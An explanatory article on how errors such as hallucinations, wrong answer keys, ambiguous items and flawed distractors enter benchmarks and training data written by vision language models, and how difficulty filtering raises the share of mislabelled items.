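# Errors in Benchmarks and Training Data Generated by Vision Language Models

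## What a model-generated benchmark is and what counts as an error in it

A vision language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can ask it how many buses are in a photograph of a street, or what the total is on a scanned invoice. In simpler designs, a neural network called the vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small connecting layer converts these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. For the newest families, developers train a single network on images and text together, as the survey *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

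Developers compare VLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Each item has one image or video, a question, any answer options, and an answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example in which the image shows an odd moustache, the question is what the moustache is made of, and the key is "Bananas". A model's score is usually the share of items on which its answer agrees with the key. A benchmark is model-generated when another model, the generator, wrote the questions, the keys or both.

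Generated questions and answers also serve as training data for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The training program feeds the model an image and a question, compares the words the model predicts with the stored answer, and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. If a stored answer in a benchmark is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point and any model that makes the same mistake gains one. Fine-tuning on a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it.

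### Why developers let models write the items

Writing items by hand is slow. For MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, 50 students collected existing questions from textbooks and lecture materials. For other benchmarks, one group of people writes new questions and another answers them. Li and colleagues describe this fully human method alongside two mixed ones, in which people start the dataset, a model enlarges it, and people then check some or all of it. Because "model-generated" covers very different amounts of human checking, it helps to find out early how much of a benchmark people checked.

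A benchmark also becomes saturated once most models answer nearly every item correctly, and its scores then no longer separate one model from another. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that replacements come too slowly, above all for stress tests, which examine one ability under deliberately misleading conditions. Building a stress test from real photographs requires finding many rare scenes, whereas their pipeline needs only a new written task description for each new topic. They produced 1,000 questions on 600 images, including one of a laboratory with a toaster where the microscope should be. Six recent VLMs averaged 22.6% on these questions. Scores that low may reflect weak models, but Lan and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can also come from a badly drawn image, an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, so they had people check every item they kept.

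### From captions to images

Generated training data for VLMs goes back to April 2023, when Liu, Li and colleagues presented LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They generated the data with a text-only version of GPT-4. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), no strong model that accepted images was publicly available at the time.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 text in place of each image. They used photographs from COCO, which already had several captions for each picture and boxes marking the objects. In their worked example, five captions describe people with luggage around a black vehicle in an underground garage, and a list gives the position of each person, backpack and suitcase as four numbers. From this text GPT-4 wrote a conversation that identifies the vehicle as a black SUV, a detailed description, and a reasoning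 question about the challenges the people face. The answers are written as if by someone looking at the photograph. The only new human contribution was a few manually written examples. The result was 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions.

Liu and colleagues first trained only the connecting layer, on 595,000 images with ordinary captions, and then fine-tuned that layer and the language model together on the generated samples.

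GPT-4 had to omit or guess whatever the captions and boxes left out. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) showed LLaVA samples with wrong answers about colour and location. In November 2023 they gave 110,000 photographs, with their box annotations, to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and collected 220,000 conversations and descriptions. They then used this data in place of LLaVA's to train LLaVA-1.5, the successor model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The larger version's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, rose from 35.4 to 40.2. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, fell from 85.9 to 85.3. So a generator that received the image produced better data on the whole, but the model trained on that data was no better at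 telling which objects were absent.

By 2026, a VLM could write a test item from an image alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four versions of a question for each. For the hardest version, the model received only the image and an instruction to produce a difficult question, a step-by-step solution and a final answer. Reviewers corrected between 11.7% and 42.8% of the generated answers, depending on the version. SABRE works in the opposite order, with GPT-5.4 first writing the question, the answer key and a description of the image. An image model then generates the image from that description, so the key is correct only if the two match.

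### Generator, model under test and judge

Models can do three jobs in a benchmark. The generator writes the items, the model under test answers them, and a judge decides whether each free-text answer agrees with the answer key. Multiple-choice questions need no judge because a program can compare option letters.

Developers don't have to use three different models to write, take and grade a benchmark. In the benchmark by Singla and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the items and was also one of the eleven models tested, so it may have benefited from self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. The judge was a separate model, Qwen3-14B. It received the answer key and the tested model's answer, and was instructed to decide whether the two were equivalent. It did not receive the image, so it could not detect a wrong key.

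One of the two tests that came with LLaVA used GPT-4 to write the questions, supply the reference answers and grade the results. Liu and colleagues chose 30 COCO photographs and used their own generation pipeline to write three questions for each. Text-only GPT-4 answered the 90 questions from captions and boxes, and the model under test answered them from the image. Text-only GPT-4 then graded both sets of answers on a scale of 1 to 10. LLaVA's reported score of 85.1% is its rating relative to GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues meant GPT-4's answers as an approximate upper bound, but the quality of that bound depends on the captions. If no caption or box mentions a bicycle behind the car, the judge has no evidence for it and may well treat a correct description of the bicycle as an invention.

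### The kinds of error

Hallucination is text about an image that the image does not support. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined LLaVA's training data and sorted the hallucinations it found into objects, attributes and relations. Errors in counting and in reading text should be separate categories. Both are in the classification in *BEAR-Bench* (2026), for which four people commented on 150 wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. That classification covers errors by a model being tested, but the same kind of model is now also used to generate benchmarks and training data. *Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates factual claims and inferences from visual description, which gives two more kinds of error. In the table, the traffic lights and the kites are from LLaVA's data, and the other examples are illustrations.

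| Kind of error | Generated text | What is actually the case |
|---|---|---|
| Object | There are a few traffic lights | The image has no traffic lights |
| Attribute | The man's shirt is green | The shirt is yellow |
| Relation | People have gathered to fly kites | The people are sitting and watching |
| Count | The chair has four legs | This chair has five |
| Misread text | The shop closes at 8 | The sign on the door reads 6 |
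| Factual error | This Bauhaus lamp dates from 1890 | The Bauhaus opened in 1919 |
| Faulty inference | She is getting married today | The image shows a white dress and no other sign of a wedding |
| Ambiguous item | How many people are at the table? | Four are sitting and a waiter is standing beside them |

The first five are hallucinations, and a person can check for them by looking at the image. A factual error is a false statement about the world beyond the image, so it can't be detected from the image alone. To check an inference, a person has to judge whether the visible evidence is enough to support it. One sentence can require all three checks: "Two boys in red are waiting for the number 12 bus, which has run since 1950, to take them to school." The number of boys, the colour and the bus number are visible in the image, the year has to be checked in a transport archive, and the destination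 may be a guess. Jia and colleagues split each answer into such parts before they grade it.

An ambiguous item has a faulty question. *MMPCBench* (2026) defines ambiguity as uncertain wording about reference, quantity or scope that allows several readings, as in the example of the waiter at the table. An item is also ambiguous if the image does not determine an answer, for example because the photograph is too blurred or because the question asks for the colour of a traffic light that is not there. Such a question can still be fair if the options include one for cases where the answer cannot be determined. Lan and colleagues, for example, ask what is inside a closed box and count "unknown" as the correct choice.

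How much an error matters depends on where it occurs and how the data is used. If a benchmark scores only the final answer, an error in the accompanying explanation doesn't affect the score. But if a model is fine-tuned on the whole answer, including the explanation, it is trained on that error too.

### A wrong key or a strict scoring rule

A model can also lose a point even when its answer and the answer key are both right. In their work on LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a man's shirt and got "Yellow." under one instruction and "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." under another. If the key is "yellow" and the scoring program accepts only exact matches, it will mark the full sentence wrong. Li and colleagues report that exact matching often rejects answers that people would accept.

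The same thing happens with multiple choice. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 items filtered from candidate questions. On 10% of the items, one of the models, gpt-5-nano, replied in ordinary prose. A program that searched for an option letter could not read these replies, but a judge model could. For the other two models, the program and the judge gave identical scores. This problem comes from the form of the reply, not from who wrote the question, so it will also occur on generated items. The audit separately lists 134 items that may have wrong keys, because every readable answer was the same option and that option was not the key. Those keys could still be right, since the three models also tended to choose the same wrong option when they were mistaken.

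A reviewer can tell a wrong key from an overly strict scoring rule by writing the correct answer in the form the key uses. If that answer earns the point, the rule was too strict, and the developers can rescore the stored answers. If the key is wrong, the correct answer fails in every form, and they have to change the dataset. Real cases are often harder to classify. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) reports an analysis of 282 responses from OpenAI's o1 in which about 18% of the errors were answers that some annotators accepted although they differed from the key. The wording "some annotators" suggests that some of these items were also ambiguous.

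Most benchmarks use multiple choice instead of free text because it is easier to score, but the options let models guess. *DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and used a judge model to compare the free-text answers with the answer keys. Average accuracy over 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. A large change in score therefore does not necessarily mean that the keys contain errors.

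### Measuring how well a check works

Many pipelines include a verifier, a program or model that decides whether a generated item stays in the dataset. It can fail in two directions, by keeping bad items or by throwing away good ones. Take 100 generated items, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad:

| | Verifier keeps | Verifier discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad items | 6 | 14 | 20 |
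| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The false accept rate is the share of bad items that the verifier keeps, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The false reject rate is the share of good items that it discards, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of kept items that are good, here 72 of 78, or about 92%. Recall is the share of good items that it keeps, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Recall always equals 100% minus the false reject rate.

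Some researchers treat the verifier as a detector of errors and count bad items instead of good ones. Precision is then the share of discarded items that were bad (14 of 22, or about 64%), and recall is the share of bad items that were discarded (14 of 20, or 70%). One pair of figures looks far better than the other even though the verifier and the items are the same, so a reported precision means little unless readers know which items the researchers were counting.

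Precision also depends on how many of the items were bad to begin with. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks 100 items of which 50 are bad, it keeps 45 good items and 15 bad ones, and precision drops from 92% to 75%.

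## Writing the questions and answers: where errors enter

To generate a dataset, a developer chooses the images, decides what information to give the model, and instructs it to write questions and answers. For multiple-choice questions, a model also writes the wrong options. Many developers then use a model to reword or translate the items. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the model at the next step usually treats its input as correct.

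In an invented example, a developer gives a text-only model the caption of a photograph, "A tram passes a café in Lisbon", and the tram's position in the image. The model writes that passengers are waiting at the stop, because texts about trams often mention waiting passengers. The photograph shows no passengers and no stop, so this is a hallucination.

The developer then asks for a harder question, and the model writes "In what year did electric trams start running in this city?" with 1873 as the answer. Lisbon got horse-drawn trams in 1873, but electric trams didn't start running until 1901. A better view of the photograph would not have prevented this factual error.

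Another question asks what kind of shop the tram is passing. The key, "a café", is correct, but a second model writes the wrong options and includes "a bakery". The shop is a pastelaria, which sells both cakes and coffee, so both answers are defensible. Last, a model translates "How many glasses are on the table?" into German without seeing the photograph and chooses *Brillen*, the word for spectacles. The key is still "two", which is wrong for the German question because there are no spectacles on the table.

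### What the generator receives

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write LLaVA's data from text alone, and developers still work this way with long videos. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds the IMAVB benchmark from 500 movie clips of one to five minutes. Models first captioned each clip in three passes, and Qwen3.5-27B then wrote four multiple-choice questions per clip from the combined description. The method ranked the passes by how much to trust them, to stop captions based on sound alone from adding visual events. Without such a rule, a model that receives only the sound of a slam could write that a man slammed a door.

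Half of the 2,000 questions contain a deliberate mistake. For example, the original question might mention a man in a maroon shirt, while the altered copy mentions a man in a blue shirt. For the altered copy, the answer key lists "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" as the correct choice, which is wrong if the altered detail also happens to be true.

Nguyen and colleagues watched every clip with sound and checked all 2,000 items. They first flagged 198 for a wrong answer or an invalid alteration, but after discussing each one, they dismissed 133 flags as too strict. They edited 63 items, or 3.15%. That rate is low for questions written from captions, but they were checking their own benchmark, could see the answer key, and decided among themselves which flags to dismiss.

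Questions and answers can also be written from computer code instead of a caption. CoSyn-400k is a set of charts, tables and diagrams drawn by programs, and its original questions and answers were written from the code without the finished image. A label that is cut off in the drawing is still complete in the code, so an answer can match the code but be impossible to read from the image. Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, therefore discarded those questions when they built Multi-PixMo, a training set in five European languages, and had Qwen3-VL-235B write new ones from the images. However, only about 88% of the drawings were acceptable, and a model can't write a reliable answer about a chart with illegible labels.

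When the generator does receive the image, its typical mistake is to misperceive it. In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,816 endoscopy images (photographs from inside the digestive tract). The prompt covered twelve diagnostic questions, such as how many polyps there are and whether there is any bleeding. Four experts then checked the resulting reports against the images, marked incorrect sentences as hallucinated, and corrected them. Only 30.39% of the reports were entirely correct, 67.84% mixed correct and incorrect sentences, and in 1.7% every sentence was wrong. GPT-4o is an older general-purpose model and endoscopy is a specialist subject, so these figures don't carry over to a 2026 model describing a street photograph.

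Vision language models find everyday photographs easier, but they still do some tasks badly. For one part of Multi-PixMo, Qwen3-VL-235B used the images to answer open questions that people had written. About 40% of its answers to counting questions were wrong. Annotators corrected all of these by hand, and Baiamonte and colleagues left counting questions out of the audit that followed. In that audit, two annotators per language judged 125 answers each. The share of answers whose content they accepted ranged from 77.2% in French to 92.8% in German. In rejected examples from the whole dataset, the team found confusion between left and right, colours misjudged in poor light, and plausible details that nobody could confirm. For instance, one French caption makes a claim about papier-mâché crab legs that cannot be checked from the photograph.

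Many developers give the generator an existing annotation with the image, which helps as long as the annotation is right. The captions in Multi-PixMo began as spoken descriptions transcribed by speech recognition software. Qwen3-VL-235B received each transcript with its image and was told to use the image only to check or clarify the transcript. One transcript gave the text on a worker's shirt as "Haussmann Supply", and the model corrected it to "HOSMER SUPPLY". Where the image was less clear, the model repeated the transcript's mistakes. Baiamonte and colleagues trace a substantial part of the content errors to source data like this.

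These datasets differ in too many ways to show which input is safest. The comparison by Singla and colleagues is more useful here because the images and the generator stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro always received the image, and only the accompanying text varied:

| Text supplied with the image | Answers that reviewers corrected |
|---|---|
| The original question and its answer | 118 of 540 (21.9%) |
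| Simpler questions about the image, written in one go | 63 of 540 (11.7%) |
| The original question, simpler questions written one at a time, and a summary of that chat | 64 of 540 (11.9%) |
| None | 231 of 540 (42.8%) |

The model needed almost four times as many corrections when it wrote questions from the image alone as when it had simpler questions to build on. Some of this gap must come from the difficulty of the image-only questions, which Claude rated the hardest, at 4.07 on a five-point scale against 3.64 to 3.77 for the others. Singla and colleagues take the high correction rate as a sign of difficulty rather than careless generation. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, because a generator that writes questions too hard for it to answer still produces wrong answer keys.

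The figure of 42.8% may be too low, because the reviewers saw each proposed answer before judging it and quite possibly let some wrong ones through. They left about 57% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers unchanged, but the same model scored only 35.9% when it was later tested on these questions. Strict grading could explain part of the difference, and it may also be easier to answer a question while choosing it than to answer it on a test.

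### Making the image from a prompt

A developer can also start with text and have an image model make the picture, as Lan and colleagues did for SABRE. The question writer then can't misread the picture, but the picture may not match the text.

The pipeline in *AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the name of an ability, such as spatial understanding. A VLM divides the ability into 24 narrower topics and writes ten image descriptions per topic at each of three levels of difficulty, 720 in total. One easy example describes a polished red apple on a white surface. A hard one describes a black cat on a windowsill, a rain-streaked window that reflects the room, and a city skyline at sunset. The image model Flux-1.1-Pro turns each description into a picture.

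To check the picture, the VLM writes simple questions from the description, such as "Is there a wooden chair in the image?", and the pipeline tests whether the answers from the picture match the expected ones. The picture's score is the share of answers that match. Easy pictures need a score of 1, while medium and hard ones need at least 0.8. If the score is too low, the image model tries again. If a picture passes with a score below 1, the pipeline records the mismatches. One of three VLMs, chosen at random, then writes the test question from the description and the list of mismatches, without seeing the picture.

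Suppose the description has three people at a table outside the Lisbon café, but the image model draws four. If a simple question covers the number of people and the VLM counts them correctly, the mismatch goes on the list and the question writer can allow for it. If no simple question covers the number, or the VLM miscounts, the question writer may use "three" from the description as the correct answer. Even a score of 1 means only that the picture passed the questions the VLM asked.

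Five people compared the finished questions and answers with the pictures. By majority vote, they accepted 95.20% of the easy items, 88.13% of the medium ones and 84.55% of the hard ones. Hard pictures contain more that can go wrong, and the pipeline accepts them at a lower score than easy ones, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the lower acceptance rate.

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used generated pictures to test models' knowledge of everyday culture in 16 regions. The answers came from an earlier dataset of text questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made 4,916 pictures, one for each combination of answer and region. Models' scores on these pictures differed by only 1.7% from their scores on real photographs that people had selected. This is reassuring about the pictures on average, but individual pictures can still be wrong.

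These pictures may also give away the answer, even when the answer key is correct. The prompt for each picture named the region that the test question asks for, so the image model may well have added local clothing or lettering that identifies it. Twelve models averaged 69.82% with the pictures and 52.03% when the question named the food or object in words instead. Tan and colleagues suggest extra cultural cues in the images as the likely reason.

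### Wrong options that turn out to be right

Wrong options should be tempting, but the more tempting they are, the closer they come to being second correct answers. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoConverter, a pipeline that writes wrong options for existing questions and their answer keys. GPT-4o performs every role. Five proposers each write options that imitate one kind of mistake: a misunderstood concept, a misread image, faulty reasoning, mishandled data or a bias in the question. A reviewer suggests improvements, and a selector picks the three hardest options. An evaluator then compares the options with the key and rates the item from 1 (ambiguous or with several correct answers) to 5 (clearly only one correct answer). If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the options,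 up to three times.

In one AutoConverter example, the question is what a painting focuses on. The correct answer is the "idea of Manifest Destiny", the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was meant to expand across the continent. One of AutoConverter's wrong options is a focus on the sublime in nature, and the reason given for choosing it is "Visually correct". Someone could defend that option by describing what is in the painting. People write such options too, and the original item had nearly the same one.

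Zhang and colleagues also ran the pipeline without the refiner on questions from MMMU. The average rating fell from 4.69 to 4.28, and the average accuracy of four models fell from 40.7% to 37.8%. Accuracy probably fell partly because some questions had a second correct answer, and a model that chose it was marked wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred these lower-rated questions because they seemed harder.

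They then applied AutoConverter to 9,450 questions from 20 datasets to make a benchmark called VMCBench. Six doctoral students checked every question with a rating below 5 and a random sample of the rest:

| Evaluator's rating | Questions | Checked by people | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 1,101 | 95% |

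Zhang and colleagues recommend that future developers keep only questions rated 5. Based on the table, about 380 of the questions rated 1 to 4 are bad. If 5% of the questions rated 5 are also bad, that adds about 410. The rule would therefore keep about half of all the bad questions, a false accept rate of roughly 52%, although 95% of the questions it keeps would be good. It would also discard about 920 good questions, a false reject rate of roughly 11%.

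The evaluator misses so many errors partly because it does not check whether the answer key is correct. Of the errors the students found, 59% were already in the original datasets' answers, and a question with a wrong key can still have three other options that clearly differ from that key. Zhang and colleagues removed every question the students had marked as incorrect, which left 9,018. About 7,050 of these received the top rating and were never checked by a person, so at the 5% rate about 350 faulty questions are still in VMCBench.

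AutoBench-V has a riskier way of making options harder. It gives a VLM a question and its options, with the correct option labelled as incorrect, and asks for the "correct" answer. The VLM's answer then replaces one or more of the wrong options. Bao and colleagues introduced this step because models could answer too many questions without the picture. On basic understanding, models' scores without the picture were mostly between 40% and 60% before the change and considerably lower after it. But if a question has two correct answers, a VLM told that the first is incorrect is likely to give the second, such as "a bakery" instead of "a café" for the shop in Lisbon, and that correct answer then becomes a wrong option.

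### Rewording and translation

Rewriting can introduce errors into a correct item. Khanal and colleagues turned their endoscopy reports into question-and-answer pairs by having ChatGPT find the answers to twelve diagnostic questions in the text. They measured a hallucination rate of 4.29% in this step, so they checked the reference answers by hand. These were not errors of perception, because ChatGPT was working only from the written reports.

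Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to reverse questions, so that a question about what people in a certain region eat became one about which region a certain dish belongs to. Three annotators checked the 313 reworded templates, and 39 (12.5%) needed correction. Even a well-worded reversed question may have several correct answers. "Rice pudding" can be a good answer for one region, for example, but people eat it in many places. The team therefore removed items in which a region offered as a wrong option would also have been correct.

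Translation did less harm in the cases that people checked. The annotators of Multi-PixMo accepted between 95.6% and 99.6% of the translated questions, depending on the language, even though the model had translated them without the image. A mistake like *Brillen* requires a word with two meanings in a sentence that does not make clear which one applies, and most questions about photographs are less ambiguous. Baiamonte and colleagues also translated five existing English benchmarks into the other four languages. Any wrong keys in the English versions are now likely to be in all five languages, because even an accurate translation preserves them.

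### Why the error rates cannot be averaged

The published error rates run from about 3% to about 70%:

| Dataset and generator | Sample | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy reports, GPT-4o | 1,816 reports | At least one sentence in the report disagrees with the image | about 70% |
| Endoscopy reports, GPT-4o | 366 test images, 12 questions each | The report's answer to a question differs from the corrected report | 14% |
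| Questions from the image alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 answers | Reviewers changed the answer | 42.8% |
| Multi-PixMo answers, Qwen3-VL-235B | 250 judgements per language, no counting questions | The content of the answer is wrong | 7.2% to 22.8% |
| AutoBench-V, three VLMs | Hard items | Most evaluators rejected the question and answer | 15.45% |
| VMCBench, GPT-4o (wrong options only) | 1,101 items with the top rating | The key is wrong or a second option is correct | 5% |
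| IMAVB, Qwen3.5-27B | All 2,000 items | The item needed editing | 3.15% |

The error rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of five, although both are for the same generator and the same kind of report. In the first row, a report that answers twelve questions counts as wrong if a single sentence is wrong. If each of twelve statements independently had a 9.5% chance of being wrong, only about 30% of reports would contain no error (0.905^12 ≈ 0.30). The 14% in the second row may be slightly too low, because ChatGPT did the grading and the corrected reports are edited versions of GPT-4o's own text. The first row matters more for fine-tuning a model on whole reports, while the second is closer to the error rate to expect when turning the reports into a benchmark of short questions.

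People also checked the data at different stages. The 5% for VMCBench is what remained after the evaluator and the refiner had finished, while the experts saw the endoscopy reports exactly as GPT-4o wrote them. The rate for Multi-PixMo excludes counting, the task on which the generator did worst.

The number of errors found also depends on the reviewers. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the Multi-PixMo captions in all five languages, but the annotators accepted the content of 96.4% of the Italian captions and only 83.2% of the English ones. The model seems unlikely to misread photographs more often when it writes in English. The photographs differed between languages, but stricter annotators are probably the main reason for the gap. The two French annotators, who accepted the fewest captions, also agreed with each other least. Across the languages, many disagreements were over borderline matters, such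 as whether an object was white or grey.

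## Selecting hard questions without collecting wrong answers

Many developers run a few strong models on their candidate questions and keep only the questions those models get wrong. This difficulty filter is meant to keep the benchmark from becoming saturated too soon. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a visual benchmark made from questions that people had posted online with a picture. Its developers ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 on the questions and removed the easy ones. *HeurekaBench* (2026) filters text questions written by a model, discarding every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer correctly.

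A difficulty filter only compares a model's answer with the answer key. *VISTAQA* (2026) shows cases in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro miscounted cushions, food items and the dots on dice while writing questions. Suppose a generator counts eleven dots on a pair of dice showing two sixes and stores "eleven" as the key. A filter model that correctly answers "twelve" is marked wrong, so the developer keeps the question as a hard one. The result looks the same when the key is right and the filter model miscounts the jars in a photograph of a crowded shelf. Asking again doesn't expose the error, since a model that can count the dots will keep answering "twelve".

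### How filtering raises the share of wrong keys

Take N items, and let π be the share of them that have a wrong key. The filter keeps a share c of the wrong-key items and a share f of all items. That leaves πcN wrong-key items among fN survivors, so the share of wrong keys among the survivors, θ, is

θ = π × c / f

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items (5%) have wrong keys, which is about the error rate that reviewers found among the top-rated questions in VMCBench. The filter model fails 10% of the 950 sound items (95) and disagrees with the key on 95% of the 50 bad ones (47 or 48). About 142 items survive, so θ, the share of survivors with wrong keys, is 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.142, or one third. The filter adds no wrong keys, but the share rises because it removes 855 sound items and only two or three bad ones.

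The result depends on how the filter model behaves on each kind of item:

| Sound items it fails | Wrong keys it disagrees with | Survivors | Survivors with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 142 | 33% |
| 2% | 95% | 66 | 71% |
| 10% | 50% | 120 | 21% |
| 10% | 5% | 97 | 3% |

The filter model in the second row is stronger than the one in the first and fails fewer sound items, so items with wrong keys make up most of what is left. In general, the share of wrong keys rises whenever the filter model disagrees with wrong keys more often than it fails sound items.

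### Measuring the effect on ImageNet

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on the validation set of ImageNet, 50,000 photographs that each have one of 1,000 class labels. People have relabelled the whole set twice, in projects called ReaL and ReImageNet, so Guo could apply any filter and count the wrong labels among the images it kept. Of the original labels, 11.1% are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. These figures don't describe data generated by VLMs, because people chose the labels and the filter models were classifiers, which pick a class and don't write text.

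The study used 103 public classifiers, 67 of them trained on ImageNet's labels. One of the 67, a ResNet-50, misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Sixty-six of the 67 (the last was not ready in time) all misclassified the same 1,892 images. Of those that ReImageNet's annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the hard questions a developer wants, correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

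The counts imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images passed this filter, against less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. So a filter can remove most of the wrong labels and still leave a set that is mostly wrong. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label, a common way to look for label errors. Among the same number of images from the bottom of that ranking, 58% had wrong labels. A developer who applies a strict difficulty filter thus keeps a set with about as many label errors as a method designed to find them would pick out.

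The problem was worse with better classifiers, as the formula implies. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the apparent mistakes made by AlexNet, an early and weak network, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

The share of wrong labels depended mostly on how many images survived, whether the filter used more models or more views of each image. Guo fitted a curve to 462 filters, which works out at roughly

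θ ≈ 1.3 × π × f^−0.47

With π at 11.1%, if a filter keeps a tenth of the images, about 43% of the remaining labels should be wrong. Each time the share of images kept halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. Separate curves for each type of filter also predicted the results for the other 36 classifiers, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. The fit is good, but it was tested on the same photographs.

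The questions in VQA v2 are closer to the items in a VLM benchmark. They are open questions about photographs, each with answers from ten people, and the most common answer is the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people had given it, and ran six VLMs on 50,000 questions. The share of questions with a disputed answer was 19% overall, a median of 44% among those that a single model failed, and 66% among those that all six failed. The ImageNet curve predicted these shares to within 1.6 percentage points on average. However, a disputed answer isn't always wrong. For a question about what a man is doing, the official answer is "dissecting worm", and the other answers include "examining". Many of the disputed items are more ambiguous than wrongly keyed. Strict scoring also caused some of the rise in disputed answers among failed questions, because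 a model failed unless it gave the official answer exactly.

### Where the curve fails

Guo also applied the published rules of three filtered benchmarks to ImageNet, and tried the strictest filter on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way:

| Filter | Images that survive | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
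| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 zoomed crops | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model fails on ten crops, choosing among 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

The ImageNet-A rule does not fit the curve because the model could choose among only 200 classes. It could no longer confuse an image with the other 800, and this seems to have turned its disagreements with correct and incorrect labels into agreements about equally often. When the model could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images remained after filtering, and 28% of those had wrong labels, which is close to the curve. Multiple-choice questions restrict the answers even more, so the curve may well overestimate the errors in a filtered multiple-choice benchmark.

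The curve is wrong in the other direction when the filter models rarely fail a sound item. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The strictest filters left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. Strict filtering can therefore leave a high share of wrong labels even when the starting set has few.

ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels by hand and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. Guo traced half of the benchmark back to ImageNet and found that 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. One annotator, who saw no model outputs, checked a sample from the other half and found wrong labels on 41% of the images that could be decided. Replacing the wrong labels in the ImageNet half raised the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point, because the model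 also lost credit for some answers that had matched a wrong label.

In ImageNet-A, the same annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images they could judge, no more than in ImageNet itself. This estimate is loose because the annotator marked 60 of the 200 sampled images as unclear. After the filter, people had selected clear photographs of single objects, which probably removed most of the errors. AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a VLM, is similar. On a comparable measure, 10.5% of its questions have a disputed answer, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Other people had also checked whether each question could be answered from the image.

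### Questions that much stronger models fail

Audits of difficult text benchmarks suggest that this problem has grown as models have improved. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 98 of 202 physics questions that experts had written for Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists found that 86 of these failures came from a faulty question or answer, four from grading errors, and only eight from mistakes by the model. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 programming problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them.

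Neither team gave the same review to the questions that the models answered correctly, so the effect of selecting failures is uncertain. At least 86 of the 202 physics questions (43%) were faulty before selection, so selecting the failures at most doubled the share of faulty questions. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) found wrong labels on 37 of 100 failures among visual questions generated by rules from human annotations.

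### When the filter model makes the same mistake

If the filter model also counts eleven dots on the dice, its answer matches the wrong key and the developer discards the question as easy. The last row of the table of 1,000 items shows this case, with the filter model disagreeing with only 5% of the wrong keys. The questions that remain then have a smaller share of wrong keys than the original set.

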